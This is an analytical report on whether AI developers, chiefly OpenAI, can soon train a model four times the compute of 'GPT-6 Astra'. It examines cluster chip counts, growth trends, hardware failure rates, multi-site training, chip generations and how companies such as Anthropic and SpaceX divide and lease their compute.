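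The ratio between the two clusters' compute is more reliable than either total. If OpenAI trains its next model for as long as Astra, at the same precision and utilization, four times as many chips would supply four times the compute, whatever those values are. But if utilization fell from 35% to 25% on the larger cluster and OpenAI stopped after 60 days instead of 90, the larger run would use only 1.9 times as much compute, too little to count as a generation.

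### Where the two chip counts come from

Greg Brockman of OpenAI called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch. He gave no upper limit and did not say whether all the GPUs were used for the whole run. Axios reports that the chips are at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, which means the Abilene campus.

The second number comes from Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. On September 6, three days after the launch, he posted on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips in NVLink72 racks, with "400K GPUs coming online next". He must have meant about 100,000 GPUs in some 1,400 racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that the first figure could also be read as 100,000 racks, and PC Gamer reported it that way, but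 power use rules that out. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. A GB200 chip with its share of the surrounding equipment needs about 2.2 kilowatts, so that many would need nearly 16 GW, about nineteen times the IT power of the whole Abilene campus.

The 400,000 figure is harder to interpret. Huang gave no date or place and did not say whether it included the chips that had trained Astra. He also has a financial reason to make the next cluster sound large and imminent. As The Next Web notes, NVIDIA invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and the 400,000 chips are revenue it has not yet booked. But he is well placed to know how many chips his company has agreed to deliver.

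Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, shown below, offer a partly independent check. Epoch AI published all but the September figure in June, three months before Huang's post. The September figure follows from Oracle's statement about deliveries. Each GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Date | H100-equivalents at Abilene | Equivalent in GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130,000 | about 50,000 |
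| December 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 | about 100,000 |
| May 2026 | 510,000 | about 200,000 |
| September 2026 | 764,000 | about 300,000 |
| November 2026 (projected) | about 1 million | about 400,000 |

Both of the executives' numbers fit the evidence from the campus. In early 2026 its two working buildings held about 100,000 chips, which matches the size of the Astra run. Brockman's word "first" also fits. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, GPT-5.5, at Abilene on GB200 systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so most of its training must have happened when the site had no more than about 100,000 chips.

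The full campus should have about 400,000 chips, the same as Huang's figure. He was also replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the campus and who had just called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Huang was probably giving the total for the finished site, including the chips that trained Astra.

If he instead meant 400,000 additional chips, most of them must be outside Abilene. Oracle had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings by September 10, so only about 100,000 chips were still to come there. In June, Epoch AI expected two other OpenAI sites to open around the turn of the year, Stargate UAE with 250,000 H100-equivalents and Shackelford in Texas with 310,000. If their chips are as fast as GB200s, these two sites and the rest of Abilene would add about 320,000 chips. The second building at Fairwater Wisconsin, due in February, would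 take the total past 400,000 if OpenAI got all of it. So 400,000 more chips by early 2027 is believable, but they would be spread across sites thousands of miles apart.

The match makes it unlikely that either man exaggerated greatly, although Epoch AI's estimates and Huang's round number may both come from the same plan for about 50,000 chips per building. The match also suggests that one campus will soon have four times the chips that Astra's run needed. It doesn't show that all those chips can work on a single run, or that OpenAI will take them from customers and experiments to do one.

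### Set beside past growth

On the old trend, training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year, so a fourfold increase took from a little over 10 months to 12 months. To stay on that trend, a run four times the size of Astra's would have to appear between mid-July and early September 2027.

That deadline assumes that Astra was on trend, and it may not have been. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the day OpenAI released Astra. Fivefold growth would have reached 5.4 × 10²⁷. Starting from GPT-4.5 instead gives 2.5 to 3.4 × 10²⁷. If Astra took 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used about an eighth to a quarter of the compute that the trend implies, and a run on 400,000 chips in 2027 would only match the fourfold trend's level for September 2026. Astra would have been on trend if OpenAI had trained it in 8-bit arithmetic for about five and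 a half months.

The growth rate of "four to five times a year" is also approximate. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 has a 90% range of 3.6 to 4.9, and it excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year. Training compute for OpenAI's largest models grew about five times a year from 2017 to 2024, but the range is three to ten because there are so few models.

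On a more recent page, updated on November 5, Epoch AI (2026) still reports that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But a six-year average could hide a slowdown in the last year or two.

Epoch AI split the growth into three parts for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.7 a year, the length of runs by 1.5, and the speed of each chip by 1.4. These multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because some figures are missing for some models. Utilization rose by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had data on only 22 models and left it out.

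The step from 100,000 to 400,000 chips would be unusual because the whole increase would come from the number of chips. At the usual growth of 1.7 times a year, quadrupling that number would take more than two and a half years. The speed of each chip will hardly change if the larger cluster also uses Blackwell hardware, as Abilene seems to. But if OpenAI trained for 138 days instead of 90, in line with the usual yearly increase in run length, about 260,000 chips would be enough for a fourfold step. Abilene had more than that by September.

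Clusters have grown more slowly than training compute, which has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the ten leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025, half from more chips and half from faster ones. That figure includes publicly owned machines, which grew more slowly, and doesn't account for developers' move to lower precision. For company-owned systems, measured at their highest speed in any of the usual precisions, the rate was 3.0. Training runs also got 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for the rest of the growth in training compute (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2).

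So the old trend in training compute depended on runs getting longer. If the nine-month limit is right, runs would stop getting longer around 2027, and the compute used in the largest runs would then grow only about as fast as the largest clusters. Epoch AI estimates that single sites have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2024, which is a little faster than the 3.0 for earlier years but not enough to make up for the end of longer runs.

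Another of their findings suggests that developers have already used up some spare capacity. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and the largest site in the world was only two to three times that size in the first five months of 2026, when it grew from about 470,000 to 760,000. The older comparison is uncertain because the dataset includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest runs. But if it is roughly right, developers used to be able to make a run much larger by using more of an existing machine, and OpenAI now has much less room to do that.

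OpenAI's Abilene site will have grown from 250,000 H100-equivalents to about a million in ten or eleven months. That is roughly five times a year, which keeps up with the faster version of the trend. Abilene can't sustain that rate because no further buildings are planned there for OpenAI. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI.

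### From installed chips to a released model

A new cluster's first model is ready for release months after the cluster opens. Technicians first have to install and test the racks, and engineers have to get the training software running reliably across them. The training run then takes months, followed by post-training, safety tests and preparation for release.

The first GB200 systems show how long it can take to get from new chips to a new model. Microsoft had one running in October 2024 (Lockwood, 2026, *GTC 2026 recap*). OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which it had trained partly on GB200s, 14 months later, in December 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model trained entirely on them, followed in February 2026, after 16 months. Lockwood's estimate of about a year is reasonable for the delay before a new model. Lockwood applies it to how long the newest chips take to start earning money, but that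 can happen sooner, because they can serve existing models to customers.

Some of that time went into learning to handle an unfamiliar machine. Lockwood describes the GB200 rack as very touchy. A technician who pushes in a server tray too quickly can bend a pin, and the whole rack has to come out of service for repair. This comparison also measures from the date of a single early system. Large GB200 clusters came much later, and Oracle only began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025.

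Astra had a shorter lag. Abilene reached about 100,000 chips in late December 2025, and OpenAI released the model a little over eight months later. OpenAI can't have waited for the second pair of buildings before starting the run, because Epoch AI dates those to late May, 103 days before the release. A 90-day run would have left less than two weeks for everything else, and according to Axios, OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. Most likely the run started on the first two buildings and used nearly all of their chips, perhaps spreading into the new ones later. OpenAI also needed the site for GPT-5.5 during the first months of the year, so it must either have divided the chips between the two models or trained them one after the other. That would have made it hard to train Astra for a full six months on more than 100,000 chips.

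The wait between training and release can also be long. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March. A model can therefore exist for half a year before outsiders can count it as evidence of growth.

If the last two buildings at Abilene opened in November 2026 and the next model takes about eight months from then to release, as Astra did, OpenAI would release it in July or August 2027, just early enough to stay on trend from Astra. OpenAI could also start earlier with fewer chips. The six buildings delivered by September 10 hold about three times as many chips as Astra used, and a training run three times larger than Astra's that began then would lead to a release around May 2027, also on trend. Another eight-month lag is plausible because OpenAI now knows the hardware, but both schedules have little slack, which a late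 building, a restarted run or longer safety testing could use up.

If the fourfold run takes 14 to 16 months, as the first GB200 models did, it would appear between January and March 2028. It would still be a new generation, but training compute would have grown only about 2.7-fold a year on average since Astra.

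## Whether the chips can work together on one training run

Multiplying the speed of one chip by 400,000 gives a useful total only if all those chips can train the same model together, which a large data center doesn't guarantee. Three companies share Colossus 2, and even a building with one user may have its chips on several networks. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* describes a common layout at Meta, in which zones of 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs each have their own network and a building holds at most eight zones. A full building therefore has 16,000 to 32,000 GPUs, and a larger run has to use more than one building.

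OpenAI has probably already trained one model across two buildings, since GPT-6 Astra's run most likely filled the first two at Abilene. A run on 400,000 chips would need all eight buildings there.

### How developers divide the work

Training consists of many steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of data, and the software calculates how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce its errors. The full set of adjustments is called the gradient. At the speed assumed earlier, a single GB200 chip would need about 25,000 years for a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its memory would be too small for the largest models. Developers therefore divide both the model and the data across many chips, usually in several ways at once.

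| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What they exchange | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | part of the arithmetic in every layer of the model | partial results, several times per layer | inside a rack |
| Expert parallelism | some of the specialized subnetworks in certain layers | the data that each subnetwork should process, at every such layer | inside a rack or between nearby racks |
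| Pipeline parallelism | a block of consecutive layers | the block's output, for each small portion of a batch | between racks |
| Data parallelism | a whole copy of the model and a share of the data | gradients, once per step | between buildings |

The methods near the top of the table need the fastest connections. In a Blackwell rack, each GPU can send and receive a combined 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Meta gives each GPU in its GB200 racks a network connection of 800 gigabits a second in each direction, or a combined 0.2 terabytes a second, a ninth of NVLink's speed. Developers therefore try to keep each layer's arithmetic within a rack and send only gradients over long distances.

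In data parallelism, the copies of the model have to average their gradients before the next step, so the fastest chips wait for the slowest. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026) points out that one machine that responds late can hold up all the others. The more chips there are, the more likely it is that one of them is slow. If the batch stays the same size, adding chips also gives each one less arithmetic to do per step, but the gradient it has to exchange doesn't shrink. Developers can enlarge the batch to keep the chips busy, but beyond some size the extra data in a step improves the model very little.

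Public tests of these losses have used far fewer than 400,000 chips. MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. In the November 2026 round, NVIDIA had the largest entry, with 10,240 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Google used 8,192 of its own TPU chips and reported 96% efficiency on up to 4,096 of them. Astra's run is better evidence, because a run on 400,000 chips would be only four times its size, compared with 39 times the size of NVIDIA's entry.

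### How often a larger cluster would fail

In the simplest setup, a failed chip stops the whole run. Every chip then has to reload the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since.

Four Meta engineers give a recent failure rate. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta was training its Muse Wonder models, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. If the rate per chip stays the same on larger clusters:

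47,000 GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 0.47 hours, or 28 minutes between interruptions

47,000 GPU-hours ÷ 400,000 GPUs = 0.12 hours, or 7 minutes between interruptions

Over 90 days, the smaller cluster would have about 4,600 interruptions and the larger one about 18,400. If each interruption stopped every chip in the cluster for three minutes, the smaller cluster would lose 11% of its time and the larger one 43%, so four times as many chips would do only 2.6 times as much training. With one-minute stops, they would do almost 3.6 times as much. Whether the larger run counts as a new generation could therefore depend on how quickly the cluster recovers from interruptions.

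The interruption rate per chip has hardly changed in two years. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Lee and colleagues say that later fixes have raised Meta's current figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, which would give a 400,000-chip cluster one extra minute between interruptions.

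Developers have made more progress in limiting the damage from each failure. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* starts from a similar rate, one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, and argues that keeping checkpoints in the chips' memory would allow runs on millions of GPUs. At Prometheus, Meta keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each group running as spares to replace any of the 64 in use that fail, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. Meta also limits most failures to one copy of the model, and the other copies repeat the current step and carry on.

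If each copy of the model occupies 8,000 chips, a given copy will fail about every six hours, whether the run has 12 copies or 50. Three minutes of repair then wastes less than 1% of the run's compute at either size. Repeated steps waste a larger share of time as the cluster grows. With 50 copies, one fails about every seven minutes, so if a step takes 20 seconds, repeating it after each failure wastes about 5% of the cluster's time.

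The spares are a larger loss, since they take 11% of the chips out of use. A 400,000-chip cluster would hold about 44,000 in reserve. That would lower the totals in the previous section, but the larger run would still be four times the size of the smaller one if both clusters kept the same share of spares.

Meta's results suggest that these methods work. Lee and colleagues report that goodput, roughly the share of its potential useful work that a run completes, was above 85% in pretraining and above 90% in reinforcement learning. Goodput would have to fall from 85% to below 64% for four times as many chips to produce less than three times as much compute. That could happen on a new and unstable cluster, but it would be a big drop for a team that had already trained a model on the same hardware.

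The failure rate is less certain than the calculation implies. ServerNews also reports about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, which is one per 17,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 400,000 chips would run for less than three minutes between interruptions. This rate and the one used in the calculation probably count different events or cover different periods. Meta's target is one interruption per 100,000 GPU-hours, which would be one every 15 minutes on 400,000 chips.

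### How Meta connected Prometheus

Meta has published more than most developers about how it joins buildings into one training cluster. The smallest unit at Prometheus is a group of 72 GPUs that NVLink connects closely enough for software to treat them as one large processor. In Meta's GB200 version, called Catalina, each group occupies two neighboring racks of 36 GPUs.

Ethernet networks connect the groups. Meta uses two designs, which its *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) introduced. The Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric connects clusters that fill whole buildings. The Non-Scheduled Fabric connects the largest clusters, including Prometheus, with simpler switches. Another layer, backend aggregation, joins the networks of different buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) shows an example with five buildings.

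The networks below the aggregation layer can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links between buildings can carry. If every chip sent data to another building at once, each would get less than a quarter of its normal network speed. This is acceptable for data parallelism, because the chips in a building can combine their gradients first and then send out much less data. It would be a serious problem if single layers of a model were spread over several buildings.

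Meta once emptied five adjacent data centers, dug new fiber trenches between them and quadrupled the network capacity to create a cluster of 129,000 H100s, according to Converge Digest. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a later system with 83,000 GB200 chips, also in five buildings. So connecting around 100,000 chips across adjacent buildings is familiar engineering by now, though building such a cluster doesn't prove that one training run used all of it.

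The same caution applies to Prometheus. Lee and colleagues say that Meta used the completed first phase to train its Muse models, including its current flagship, Muse Wonder, but they don't say how many chips it used for each model. They describe today's cluster as hundreds of thousands of GPUs that work "as a single machine". That number is believable, since Epoch AI's estimate of 770,000 H100-equivalents would be about 300,000 Blackwell chips. But it is the size of the whole cluster, and the largest training run may have used far fewer chips.

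Meta expects Prometheus to have about a million GPUs eventually, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,022 MW of IT power that Epoch AI says is planned for the site. GB200 systems need 2.2 kW per chip, so a million chips would draw more than twice that much. Either Meta plans to extend the cluster beyond the buildings Epoch AI counts, or its figure of a million includes something other than whole chips.

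Prometheus will also combine chips of different speeds. It has GB200 and GB300 systems, and Lee and colleagues write that systems with Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, will arrive soon. In a run that gives every chip the same amount of work, the Rubin chips would spend much of their time waiting for the others. Meta can avoid this by giving groups of faster chips more data, or by pretraining on the new chips and using the older ones for reinforcement learning.

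### Training across distant campuses

If Jensen Huang meant 400,000 chips in addition to Astra's, OpenAI would have them at several sites, some thousands of miles apart. Whether they could work together on one training run depends mainly on what data has to move between the sites.

Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, roughly the distance between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. If a developer spread each layer of a 100-layer model over both sites, with four exchanges per layer, the chips would need 400 exchanges for every small portion of data. Distance alone would add two seconds of waiting to each portion, leaving the chips idle most of the time.

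Keeping a complete copy of the model at each site works much better. If the model has two trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, the gradient is 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. Meta designs the links between a pair of its regions to carry at least 16 petabits a second, which would move the gradient in about two milliseconds. A link with 1% of that capacity would need 0.2 seconds, a small part of a step that may take tens of seconds. So pretraining across campuses looks feasible for a company that builds very large links, although each additional site adds equipment that can fail.

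Developers have trained single models across several data centers, at least on a smaller scale. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, from 2023, describes training the largest one in several data centers, with data parallelism between groups of chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model across multiple data centers. Neither company gave the distances between sites or the number of chips at each. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, but its existence doesn't show that anyone has trained a large model over it.

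The public demonstrations over the longest distances involve much smaller models. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect pretrained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, using at most 112 GPUs at a time. It reduced traffic between sites by letting each one train separately for many steps before combining the results. This method may work less well for very large models.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites because most of its work doesn't need constant communication. One set of chips runs inference to produce attempts at tasks, and another uses the graded attempts to update the model. Each group of inference chips can work alone. The text they send back is small, at a few megabytes per million tokens. They also need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. Sending two trillion parameters at one byte each would take 16 seconds over a link of one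 terabit a second, and the chips can keep working with the old copy in the meantime.

Google's reinforcement learning entry in MLPerf used 640 TPUs to do both kinds of work at once, generating computer code and training the model on the results. The training chips were idle for less than 3% of the run. The TPUs were not far apart, but in 2025 Prime Intellect tested the approach over long distances by training a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts generated by computers around the world. The main risk is that the current model learns less from attempts generated by an older copy, so the copies generating attempts can't fall too far behind.

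A developer with several campuses could therefore pretrain at its largest site and spread reinforcement learning across the others. The next large run doesn't have to fit on one campus, and the distance between sites matters less as reinforcement learning makes up more of the run.

### The change from Blackwell to Vera Rubin

The next generation could run entirely on Blackwell chips, which most of the large sites now operating have. The later sites depend more on Vera Rubin. In the November MLPerf round, NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 Rubin chips trained the DeepSeek-V3 model in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast in the other six tests, including 1.4 times as fast in reinforcement learning. CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that 256 Rubin chips were 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3 as its own GB200 entry.

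So 200,000 Rubin chips might match 400,000 GB300s for pretraining, though for reinforcement learning a developer would need closer to 290,000. The gain per megawatt is smaller than the gain per chip, because a Rubin chip draws more power than a Blackwell one. The sellers reported these results themselves, and the largest Rubin entry was a tenth the size of NVIDIA's largest GB300 entry.

CoreWeave says it used hardware customers can already buy or rent, so Rubin is past the prototype stage, but large clusters will take longer. When Meta first installed Blackwell racks at Prometheus, it had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews, and needed another year to bring the number down to 11. At the original rate, a 100,000-chip run would have stopped about every seven seconds. Like Blackwell, Rubin comes in groups of 72 GPUs, so some of what engineers learned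 from Blackwell should carry over. A developer that waits for a Rubin cluster may still lose months to similar problems.

Production problems could add to the delay. In 2024, a design flaw reduced the number of usable Blackwell chips NVIDIA got from its manufacturer and delayed large deliveries by some months. A similar problem with Rubin would barely affect a run at Abilene. It would matter much more at Hyperion, where today's chips would provide only about half the capacity Epoch AI projects for 2028.

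### Shortages and competing chips

A shortage of parts would be harder to avoid than a problem with one design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Google, Amazon and AMD rely on largely the same suppliers as NVIDIA, so a developer couldn't escape a shortage by changing brands. A shortage would reduce the total computing capacity that the industry can install, and with it the likely size of later runs. It would have little effect on chips already running, unless a developer moved them from training to serving customers because it couldn't buy more.

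At some companies, power is currently a tighter limit than chip supply. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) relays a Business Insider report that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August 2026 and around $3 billion worth each month after that. Amazon was storing some of the racks in warehouses because its data centers lacked the electricity to run them. A short delay in chip deliveries would reduce such a company's computing capacity only slightly. The stored chips are also a reason not to count NVIDIA's sales as working clusters.

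A move to competing chips would mostly change which company supplies the training compute. Google's MLPerf entry shows that thousands of TPUs can work together, and Amazon has Trainium chips at New Carlisle. A record run on either would count as a new generation even if it used no NVIDIA hardware. AMD looks less ready for the largest runs, since its biggest entry in the same MLPerf round had only 128 chips.

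Meta's purchases show how a company can buy chips from several suppliers and still train its largest models on NVIDIA hardware. In February 2026, Meta agreed to use up to 6 GW of AMD chips, which Mark Zuckerberg described as inference compute (Meta, 2026). That same month, Meta announced plans for clusters of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems (Meta, 2026). *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes Meta's own new training chip as being for models that rank and recommend content. If AMD's chips take over some of the inference, Meta will have more NVIDIA chips free for training.

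Switching to new chips can still reduce training compute somewhat, because engineers have to adapt their training software, which takes time and lowers utilization at first. Where power is the limit, less efficient chips also reduce compute. With Trainium2 chips, New Carlisle gets roughly a third less computing capacity per megawatt than the NVIDIA sites now operating.

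## Whether developers will use the clusters to train a larger model

A developer can still decide not to use a finished, well-connected cluster for a record training run. This is called repurposing, and it takes four forms: serving customers with the chips, running research experiments on them, leasing them to another company, or deliberately delaying a large run. The developer can move chips back from customers or experiments fairly quickly, but it may have to wait months for leased chips. A deliberate delay lasts until the developer is satisfied or a law changes.

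### How developers divide their computing

Anthropic has published the clearest figures, because it had to open its accounts to investors before its stock market listing in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out from the filing how the company divided its computing bill:

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
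|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute for all purposes | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, but the share of its compute that served paying customers fell from 44% to 27%, so customers were not crowding out research. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand consistently exceeded its compute. Each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7, so it could probably have earned billions more by moving chips from research to customers, but it kept about two-thirds of its compute for research and internal use.

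The filing is good evidence that a developer will reserve compute for research even when customer demand is high. It is weaker evidence about large training runs, because it doesn't separate them from small experiments or from the staff's own use of Claude, which is inference, not training.

OpenAI's split between research and inference looked similar in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI had estimated that about $9 billion went to research and development, which leaves 44% for inference. Transformer gives the same percentage, though both figures may come from the same leaks.

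### How much of its fleet a developer would need

A final training run occupies a large block of connected chips for a few months. In 2025 that was a serious obstacle for OpenAI, but its chip fleet has since grown much faster than its largest training run.

| Run | Chips | OpenAI's fleet | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP, considered in 2025 | at least 200,000 GPUs | about 500,000 GPUs | at least 40% |
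| GPT-6 Astra | 250,000 H100-equivalents | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 15% |
| Run on 400,000 GB200 chips | 1 million H100-equivalents | 6.8 million H100-equivalents (end of 2026, projected) | 15% |

Epoch AI derived the 1.7 million figure from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025. The projection for 2026 assumes that the fleet will quadruple, as it did in each of the two previous years. Epoch AI thinks this is likely, partly because OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If the fleet only triples, the larger run would need 20% of it.

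A training run that occupies 15% of a developer's fleet for 90 days uses less than 4% of the fleet's annual computing capacity. Failed starts and smaller models add to the total, but final runs clearly don't use most of a developer's compute. Freeing the right chips at the same time is harder. Inference can run on scattered or older machines, while the next large training run would probably need all eight buildings at Abilene for three months.

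Developers can often meet extra customer demand without breaking up such a cluster. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when demand exceeds its supply. Short-notice rentals usually cost more per unit of compute, but they let a company keep its best-connected chips for training.

### What a large run costs in lost revenue

One way to price a training run is to ask what the same chips could have earned from customers. At an event in Berlin, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that a 1 GW data center costs $50 billion and can generate about $40 billion in revenue a year, Asianet Newsable reports. The 400,000 chips at Abilene need about 0.82 GW of IT power, or 1.15 GW with cooling and other overhead. For a 90-day run:

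0.82 to 1.15 GW × $40 billion a year × 90/365 ≈ $8 billion to $11 billion

The same calculation for a run on 100,000 chips gives $2 billion to $3 billion.

Huang was introducing a product that gets data centers running sooner, and a high revenue figure makes that product look more valuable. But the rents other companies pay suggest he did not exaggerate much. *SpaceX*, from the newsletter Robonomics, quotes a filing in which Google agrees to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 NVIDIA chips. If these are Blackwell chips that need as much power as those at Abilene, the rent is about $49 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, renting 400,000 chips for three months would cost $10 billion. Anthropic's original lease from SpaceX, which included many older chips, works out to perhaps $28 billion a year per gigawatt.

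The larger problem with Huang's number is that it applies only to a site that sells everything it can produce. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. An OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic already had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic therefore earned less than $33 billion a year per gigawatt, because most of its chips were used for research.

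A developer loses $8 billion to $11 billion on a training run only if all the chips would otherwise have served paying customers. If it takes the chips from experiments, it loses research results, but its revenue stays the same for the time being. Huang's figure is also for revenue, not profit, and it leaves out whatever the new model later earns. The calculation is best read as an upper limit for a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute.

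### Whether experiments could crowd out the final run

Since most research compute doesn't go to final runs, experiments may compete with a larger training run for chips more than customers do. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI models do more and more of the work of improving their successors. Those models need chips, and so do the experiments they design. A company with thousands of AI models capable of doing research could find a use for almost any number of chips without training a larger model.

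But developers also use experiments to choose the recipe for a large run, and they earn nothing from a better recipe until they use it to train a model they can release. Heavy spending on experiments may therefore delay or temporarily shrink a final run, but it gives developers more reason to do one eventually.

### The Colossus lease

A developer may build data centers for its own models and then find a tenant, as happened with SpaceX's sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened Colossus 1 there in 2024 to train its Grok models. By spring 2026 the site had more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips of several types, equal to about 300,000 H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. That was nominally more computing capacity than OpenAI used for Astra.

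On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take the whole site, with more than 300 MW of capacity, to serve Claude subscribers. It doubled some of their usage limits the same day. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would also add GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June. The article also reports that the compute would go mainly to inference.

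The lease has grown a great deal since then. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what the two companies told regulators. In June, SpaceX described a lease of about 325,000 chips across both sites for $1.25 billion a month. In October, Anthropic described payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The payments would total up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. On November 23, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported Musk saying that Anthropic could ask for another 10 GW, about eight times the IT power of Colossus 2.

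Accounts differ on why SpaceX leased out Colossus 1. Musk wrote that he was willing to lease it because his company had already moved training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus described the leases as a way to earn money from unused capacity. According to a Bloomberg report retold by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and ran into communication delays, which an aging network and a mixture of chip generations made worse.

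These accounts are compatible. Mixing chip generations slows training more than inference, because in inference separate groups of chips can serve separate customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this as a likely reason SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 and kept Colossus 2, which has only Blackwell chips, for training. If so, by 2026 Colossus 1 was a poor candidate for a training run of record size, and leasing it out took little compute away from training worldwide.

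Colossus 2 matters more because it is the largest AI site in the world and suits large training runs. In May, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there while leasing some of the capacity to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). Robonomics estimated that Anthropic and Google had leased about 205,000 of the site's 550,000 chips, or nearly 40%.

The leased share is probably higher now. At Google's price per chip, the increase in Anthropic's monthly payment since June would rent about 220,000 more Blackwell chips. With the roughly 100,000 it already had at Colossus 2, Anthropic would have about 320,000 of the site's roughly 590,000 chips. If Google's 110,000 are also there, the leased share would be nearly three-quarters. These estimates are rough because the two tenants may pay different prices and some of Anthropic's new chips may be elsewhere. SpaceX would have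 160,000 to 270,000 chips left at the site, depending on whether Google's are there. That is enough for a run larger than Astra's but not for one on 400,000 chips.

The leases have probably reduced the largest run that SpaceX could do in the next few months, but they could increase the total amount of compute used for training. Anthropic uses software to assign work across all its chips as one shared pool, so serving customers on SpaceX's chips can free Amazon or Google chips for training. The leases also moved chips from a developer with spare capacity to one that was short of it and uses most of its compute for research. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the added capacity will go into its next large run.

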